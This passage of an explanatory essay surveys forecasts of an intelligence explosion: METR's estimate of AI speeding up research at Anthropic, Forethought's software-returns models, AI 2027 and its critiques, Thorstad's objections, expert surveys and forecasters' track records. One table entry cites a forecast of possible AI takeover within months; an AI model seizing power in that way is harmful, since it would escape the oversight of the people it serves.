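METR's report supplied some of those data. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, considers it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She uses the bottleneck calculation in reverse to infer that if AI has roughly doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers about four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

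The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks. Such staff estimates have a poor record, and Cotra calculated her ten from METR's doubling and her own assumptions. In METR's second trial, the ten returning developers were about 1.2 times as fast with AI and the 47 new recruits only about 1.04 times, and even Anthropic's staff claimed to be only four times as fast in April. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within months, which the OpenAI and Anthropic figures make credible, or the true acceleration is nearer the bottom of METR's range. At 1.3 times the old rate, Cotra's calculation requires researchers to be only 2.6 times as fast.

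Mowshowitz also reads the report as evidence for earlier dates, and thinks AI could be improving itself without human researchers in 2027. He was less surprised than most people, such as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation index to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That forecast assumes the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the ones Claude already leads, but OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% for different kinds of work suggest that some will be much harder.

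METR's estimate weakens Naam's claim that the data show no unusual acceleration, but it doesn't refute his main argument. Progress could double in speed and then stay at the new rate, or slow down again as improvements become harder to find. Cotra accepts that improvements become harder to find, and calculates that AI must speed up researchers more and more to keep progress at the doubled rate. She expects AI to improve fast enough to do this, while Naam does not. One year of data from one company is too little to determine which of them is right.

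## Theoretical models of an intelligence explosion

Naam and Cotra disagree about whether AI will improve at research faster than research gets harder. Theorists have argued about this since the 1960s, and their models show what the disagreement depends on.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Vernor Vinge quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and added that each new generation of machines would arrive sooner than the last.

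The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, treats this "proportionality thesis" as the core of Chalmers's argument. If we combine the three versions, the argument has six premises:

1. People will build an AI system that is at least as good as they are at designing AI.
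2. A more intelligent system is better at designing AI.
3. Each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in design ability.
4. This stays true for many generations of AI, until systems are far beyond the best humans.
5. Each generation takes no longer to build than the one before.
6. No shortage, accident or political decision stops the process.

If all six premises are true, superintelligence follows soon after the first such system. In Good's version, premise 2 is true by definition, because a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at design. For real AI systems, premise 2 is an empirical claim, since a system could be good at most things but poor at research. The other five premises are empirical in every version.

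An intelligence explosion doesn't "unquestionably" follow from Good's definition, because each generation's gain could be smaller than the last. Suppose capability is measured on a scale with a true zero, and each generation is 10% more capable than its predecessor. After 50 generations, the last system is 117 times as capable as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never reaches 22%, even though every machine designs a better one.

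### A model that depends on one number

A simple model from the economics of research makes premises 3 to 5 precise. Let A be the level of AI software and R the total research effort so far:

A = R^r

The exponent r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, counts software as doubled when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI system. A more capable system also counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as twice as many copies of the old one would.

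Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that R grows at rate A. To double A, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as much AI labour is available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) go as follows:

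| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doubling time after ten doublings | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.31 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 5.7 months | 25 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Improvements can become harder to find whether r is above, below or equal to 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the AI workforce has doubled, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

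At r = 1.2, the doubling times also add up to only about nine months, after which software would be infinitely good. This is impossible, so r has to fall at some point. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 study that fitted the same kind of curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is now about 8 billion, and its growth has slowed.

Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from software and hardware together.

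The table assumes that a thousand researchers do as much in a day as one does in a thousand days. In practice, researchers duplicate work and wait for one another. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), also from Forethought, allows for this by multiplying the exponent by p, which is 0.3 under its median assumptions. After ten doublings, the doubling time then falls only to 0.71 months at r = 1.2 and rises only to 1.7 months at r = 0.8. The value of r still determines whether progress speeds up, but the change is much more gradual.

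### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

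The figure for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant, has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort in that field by counting the researchers who published papers, which ignores differences in their skill and computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models that also range from below 1 to above 1, and describes the data on both effort and results as very imperfect.

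These figures describe human researchers with a growing supply of computers. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 and make five adjustments to estimate r for AI researchers with a fixed supply:

1. More efficient training also makes systems more capable, which raises r to 2.8.
2. Improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting, raise it to 4.
3. Computing power for experiments would no longer grow, which lowers it to 3.
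4. Researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that each larger scale of hardware offers, which lowers it to 1.7.
5. Returns get worse as software approaches its limits, which lowers it to 1.2.

They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around this median and conclude that progress would probably (about 60%) speed up, at least at first. That probability comes from spreading the range evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1, the threshold for acceleration. The first adjustment, based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity, doubles r. Without it, the median would be 0.6 and the chance of acceleration about 27%. Most of the adjustments are reasonable guesses, but changing any one of them can move r across the threshold.

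### Computing power, experiments and training time

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and more researchers don't supply it. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour can always make up for this to some degree. With the square-root formula that Cotra uses, for example, 900 times as much labour produces 30 times as much research from the same computers. Suppose instead that

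research output = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/computing power)

In another standard formula, labour is a poorer substitute for computing power. If computing power stays at 1, 900 times the labour almost doubles output, but no amount of labour can fully double it. With 1.5 times the labour, the earlier formula gives an output of 1.22 and this one gives 1.20. It is therefore hard to tell the formulas apart using data on modest speed-ups, although their forecasts for full automation are very different.

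Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop failed ones early, and use small models to predict how large ones will behave. These are good reasons to expect fixed hardware to slow progress somewhat less. But Eth and Davidson also note that if only experiments on nearly the largest systems are informative, the experiments will have to grow with the systems. After allowing for fixed hardware, they lower their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

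Training a new system can also take months. If each training run takes a fraction k as long as the one before, the total time for any number of runs stays below the length of the first run divided by (1 − k). With a first run of two months, that limit is 20 months if k is 0.9 and 8 months if k is 0.75. Long training runs would therefore delay an explosion but not prevent it, if developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs rather than to build better systems.

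### Forethought's case for a rapid explosion

Davidson and Houlden combined these factors in a simulation. It starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant and assume that software progress at that point is 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They also assume that software can improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before it reaches its limits.

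In about 60% of the runs, AI makes more than three years' worth of progress in one year, based on the recent overall rate. In about 20%, it makes more than ten years' worth. The researchers call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers. They say it is especially uncertain how far software is from its limits, which they estimated partly by comparing AI training with human learning.

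The results are in years of progress, so someone still has to judge how capable the systems would be. Davidson and Houlden rely on Ryan Greenblatt's guess about what six years of progress would bring. He guesses that 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts would become 30 million, each thinking four times as fast as before. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a median one. That would count as superintelligence in AI research, but there is no scale of research ability for measuring these gaps.

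MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the case from AI to technology in general, arguing that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Their argument requires further assumptions about factories, materials and physical experiments, and a high value of r in software research doesn't support those assumptions.

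### How AI 2027 works

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Several quantitative forecasts accompany it. One gives a date for a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do a company's programming as well as its best programmers, but much faster and in many copies. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, reconstructed the simpler of its two methods from the forecasters' written description and code:

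1. Start from METR's data on time horizons. The forecasters used a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, doubling every 4.5 months.
2. Decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. One forecaster chose six weeks and another chose ten years.
3. Extend the trend, either at a steady rate or with each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The forecasters gave each version a probability of about 40%.
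4. Bring the date forward, because AI will speed up the research.

A separate model covers the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The forecasters listed milestones, estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next, and shortened these times according to how much AI would speed up the work (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025).

titotal, a computational physicist, objects most strongly to the curve with shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, all of them together take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, and then the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon makes no difference. AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The result depends heavily on the 10%, for which the forecasters gave little justification and no range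 of uncertainty. A figure of 5% would put the infinite horizon 90 months away, and 15% would put it 30 months away.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accept that their model had important limitations and a few errors. Correcting the problems that titotal and another critic found moved one forecaster's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters defend their modeling by comparing it to war games about Taiwan, and say that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* also defends using imperfect models, though it praises titotal's technical work.

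The forecasters also reasonably defend the infinite horizon by arguing that a superintelligence would have no finite time horizon, so the curve must eventually rise steeply if such a system is possible. This supports the curve's general shape, but not the 10% figure or any particular date.

### The successor model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single three-stage model. In it, AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers. The last stage can end in superintelligence, which the project defines as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional.

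The AI Futures Project states that only some of the inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The most important ones are:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons of past AI systems | METR's measurements |
| Future growth in computing power and staff | Projection, with slower growth than in the old model |
| Time horizon at which AI can do all of a company's coding | Judgement |
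| Whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last | Judgement, on theoretical grounds |
| How fast research taste improves | Inference from how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures |

The final stage can speed itself up through research taste alone if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With median inputs, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple model. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027. In the other simulations, growing computing power can still lead to superintelligence, but usually more slowly.

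With median inputs, the new model puts the arrival of a superhuman coder almost five years later than the old one did. About two of those years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, as though ideas never became harder to find. The forecasters say that such corrections changed their views more than new data did. For Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, assuming that the time horizon's doubling time stays steady instead of shrinking also delays full automation of coding by about five years.

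Models like these help show which assumptions a forecast depends on. Anyone can change an input in the AI Futures Model and see the result, and titotal could work out what the 10% implied because the forecasters had stated it. But running a simulation thousands of times doesn't provide evidence for its assumptions. The range of results reflects the forecasters' uncertainty about their inputs, but not the chance that they chose the wrong equations. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is a useful check on the early stages, but no one has data on the final stage, in which AI does all the research.

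### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that AI may approach the human level. He doubts that it would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave humans far behind. He gives five reasons:

- A claim this unusual needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
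- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program can run faster and the rest cannot, the program can never become more than ten times as fast.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the supply of energy and the size of atoms.
- Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction.

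Thorstad also finds Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis very thin. Chalmers points out that a modest difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies convincingly that this is a single case from the very beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

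Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find is weaker than it looks, because r already allows for this. In his own example, Moore's law, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, a rise of about two million-fold. If the chips had been doing the research, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the need for them. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 7 for r in computer hardware, though they say it may be too high because manufacturers also learned from experience and from producing on a larger scale.

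The argument about linear gains depends on the scale. In chess, a gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad can fairly reply that proponents of an intelligence explosion should say which scale they mean and why progress on it would give AI the powers they expect. The software model partly addresses this objection because it measures research output instead of intelligence.

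Bottlenecks are a more serious problem, and nobody has shown that AI could avoid them all. They are most damaging to the view Thorstad criticizes, that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to a "hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. A tenfold speed-up lasting only a year could be enough for superintelligence if AI started that year as capable as the best human researchers.

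### How much better than humans could AI become?

Even very fast software progress would matter less if human experts were already close to the limits of what intelligence can achieve. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala examines this possibility by treating intelligence as the ability to predict which actions will achieve a goal.

Prediction has limits. In weather forecasting, small errors in the initial measurements grow over time. If an error doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Some critics conclude from such limits that extra intelligence soon stops being useful. Sotala replies that a limit on prediction doesn't mean humans are near it.

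Sotala then considers how people become experts. With practice, they build mental representations that let them recognise a situation and see what to do. In one of his examples, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because the fire was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. In unfamiliar situations, experts also mentally simulate what might happen. Sotala thinks AI could do better than people at both pattern recognition and simulation, and concludes that a rapid rise in its abilities can't be ruled out.

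Sotala's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, but it gives no rate of progress. His evidence also suggests an obstacle, because practice produces expertise only when people find out whether they were right. He cites a review in which chess masters and weather forecasters performed well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, who get much poorer feedback, did not.

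AI has some advantages in learning from practice, since thousands of copies can practise at once and share what they learn. This helps most when results come quickly, such as when a program checks whether a piece of code runs faster. Feedback on choices of research direction takes much longer, so AI's research taste could improve much more slowly than its coding.

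## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and the record of past predictions

Like anyone forecasting a technology that doesn't exist yet, the AI Futures Project had to guess several of its model's most important inputs. The value of such guesses depends on how well people can forecast AI. Surveys only record what people believe, while forecasting tournaments also score those beliefs once the outcomes are known. A track record compares a person's or group's predictions with events over many years, usually without rules agreed in advance.

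### How to score a probability

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives a 60% chance on five days, three of which are wet, and 0% on the other five, which are all dry. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is far more useful.

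Scoring rules capture this difference. The most common one, the Brier score, is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The first weather forecaster scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.21, and the second scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.12. The rule also encourages honesty, because a person who believes 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

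The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Pretraining loss is the same calculation applied to a language model's predictions of the next token.

### What AI researchers told the surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early survey of experts. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, and expected superintelligence within 30 years of its arrival.

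Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, ran a much larger survey in autumn 2023. They contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 people, or 15%, took part. Most of these researchers had no special skill at forecasting. Random subsets of them answered one of two questions about when machines, without help, could do human work better and more cheaply than people. One question was about every task and the other about every occupation:

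| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (1,714 people) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation (774 people) | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should happen at nearly the same time, yet the even-odds dates are 69 years apart. The researchers don't know why. Before giving a date, people asked about occupations had to consider specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through examples may have led them to later dates. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

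A second change of wording also had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, while others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. For the question about tasks, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 17 years with the first wording and in 34 years with the second.

These gaps are larger than the change that attracted the most attention, when the even-odds date for every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. That change is still informative because both surveys used the same wording. But the year 2047 means little by itself, because a large sample makes the average answer reliable, in the terms of test theory, without making it valid.

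Survey respondents also estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans, a threshold close to superintelligence, at different times after it could do every task. The median estimate was 10% after two years and 60% after 30 years. Most respondents therefore expected many years to pass between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence.

AI has already reached one of the survey's milestones, earlier than the median forecast. In 2023 the respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes,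 in September 2026.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores.

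The most surprising outcome was the gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. These would be the scores for that one question:

| | Probability | Brier score | Brier score if AI had failed | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 3.77 |
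| Specialists | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 | 2.45 |
| Someone who says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

One miss doesn't prove bad calibration, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But superforecasters also gave only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% chances to the scores that language models reached on three benchmarks. If the four questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 using the specialists'. But faster AI progress would affect all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

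The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their error on AI therefore did not come from a general tendency to expect too little change.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the extended trend. This gives some support to extrapolating measured trends, at least over three years.

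### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first year, experts gave AI a 60% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute asked both groups between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

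These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and a 50% chance by a date several years later. The definition of AGI also falls well short of superintelligence.

Respondents to the same survey forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, while the survey was still open.

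Mistakes of wording can also distort panel results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three descriptions of AI progress as the best match. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 20% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have seemed to give rapid progress a 20% chance. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

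### The records of Cotra and Kokotajlo

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a report on when AI might transform the economy. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. On January 14, 2026, she made much more specific forecasts for that year. The longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was then about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

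METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours in February. This was still below her median, but ten months remained, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. By November, the best models had reached about 40 hours. Her January median was clearly too low, though the result is near the top of the range she gave. Unless the horizon jumps in the last weeks of the year, her March guess will have been too high.

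In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that describes a boom in chatbots and heavy spending on language models. He guessed that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the almost 4 × 10²⁵ that Meta used for its largest model that year. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to have divided the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, which describes 2026 poorly.

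The scenario is impressive for its time but hard to score. Readers have to decide afterwards which sentences count as predictions and how much each one matters, and friendly and hostile readers will choose differently.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) included many numbers, which made its predictions easier to check. It treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though its authors' medians were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had been at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The 65% figure is an average across categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading a scenario they had helped write, but any reader can check the numbers.

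### Predictions that came too early

Some of the earliest forecasts were badly wrong. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists several by leading scientists. Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. I. J. Good, who published his argument for an intelligence explosion the same year, thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010.

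An archive that collects only failures can't show how often predictions fail. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to avoid this problem in 2012 with a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is near enough to interest people but too distant for anyone to soon prove the forecaster wrong.

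Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates looked just like non-experts', but this result came from a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace discovered in 2016 and both researchers acknowledged. Critics of AI forecasting have often repeated the mistaken finding. The error does not affect the clustering of dates, although a database of published predictions probably contains too many bold ones.

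Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the technological singularity shows how wording affects whether a prediction can be proved wrong. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. He also wrote that people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, or by 2023. Nobody can say whether that came true, because the means could have existed for years before anyone used them.

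Ray Kurzweil has made far more predictions than Vinge, and he rates their accuracy much higher than other evaluators do. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 127, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong later asked nine volunteers to rate a similar list of 172. About 43% of their ratings were true or weakly true, 43% false or weakly false, and the rest undecided. A later group of volunteers rated more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as simply false. He was usually right about what would become possible, but he expected people to use it widely sooner than they did. His best-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, is still open.

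The volunteers had no stake in the result, so their ratings are more trustworthy than Kurzweil's own. Their many "weakly" and "undecided" ratings are also a sign that he worded the predictions loosely.

### Why recent forecasts look both too slow and too fast

Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. In August 2025, for example, he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

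AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon replace radiologists.

Todd mostly covers forecasts of test scores, company revenue and other narrow measures, while the ledger lists the most prominent public predictions, several of them about jobs and workplaces. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. People have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve at tasks with clear answers, but the boldest public predictions overestimated how soon it would replace people. Forecasters could make either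 mistake about superintelligence.

### Bengio's objection to dates

A newspaper article in January 2022 forecast AI a billion times smarter than the human brain by mid-century. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, replied in *Superintelligence* that there was no scientific basis for predicting when superintelligence will arrive. Because research can be stuck on a problem for decades or advance quickly after a breakthrough, he advised readers to be more skeptical of more precise predictions.

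He was confident that machines smarter than people are possible, because the brain is a machine and computers can have more memory and fewer biases. He thought it far from certain that machines could be wildly smarter than people.

Bengio changed his mind about the timing after ChatGPT and GPT-4. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that it could now arrive within a few years or decades. This is a large change, but such a wide range expresses uncertainty, so it is consistent with his objection to precise dates. His case also shows that people who refuse to give a date can still have expectations about timing.

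### The dates given in late 2026

Forecast dates have mostly moved closer. The median date for a first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly.

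Some revisions have instead pushed timelines later. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AGI before 2029 now seemed substantially less likely. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

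METR's report on Anthropic then led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI.

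These are some of the main forecasts from 2026:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (April–May) | AGI | Median of 2050, if it arrives by 2100 |
| Superforecasters (April–May) | AGI | Median of 2047, if it arrives by 2100 |
| AI Futures Project (November) | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel (November) | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
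| Paul Christiano (November) | Possible takeover by AI | Within 6 to 12 months |

The last two come from *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which collects reactions to the METR report. Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback. The panel answered before the METR report and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so its members might now give different dates.

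The AI Futures Project reached its date by several methods. Projecting AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. The project's own model gives February 2027 when limited to the simulations that match METR's estimate. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems because nearly all of these methods depend on the same few months of data, mostly from one company.

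Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the METR report concerns only AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence later already accept that AI may automate AI research, but they doubt that it will then quickly master fields where useful data are scarce and slow to collect. METR's measurements don't bear on that doubt.

Tadepalli also questions how much AI helps researchers, using two surveys with different wording. Anthropic's staff informally reported working 12 times as fast with AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. He calculates that this implies working only about 1.3 times as fast. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's researchers would still have had GPT-5.2,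 but a ninefold gap still matters for an estimate that relies on what staff report.

### From near-term questions to superintelligence

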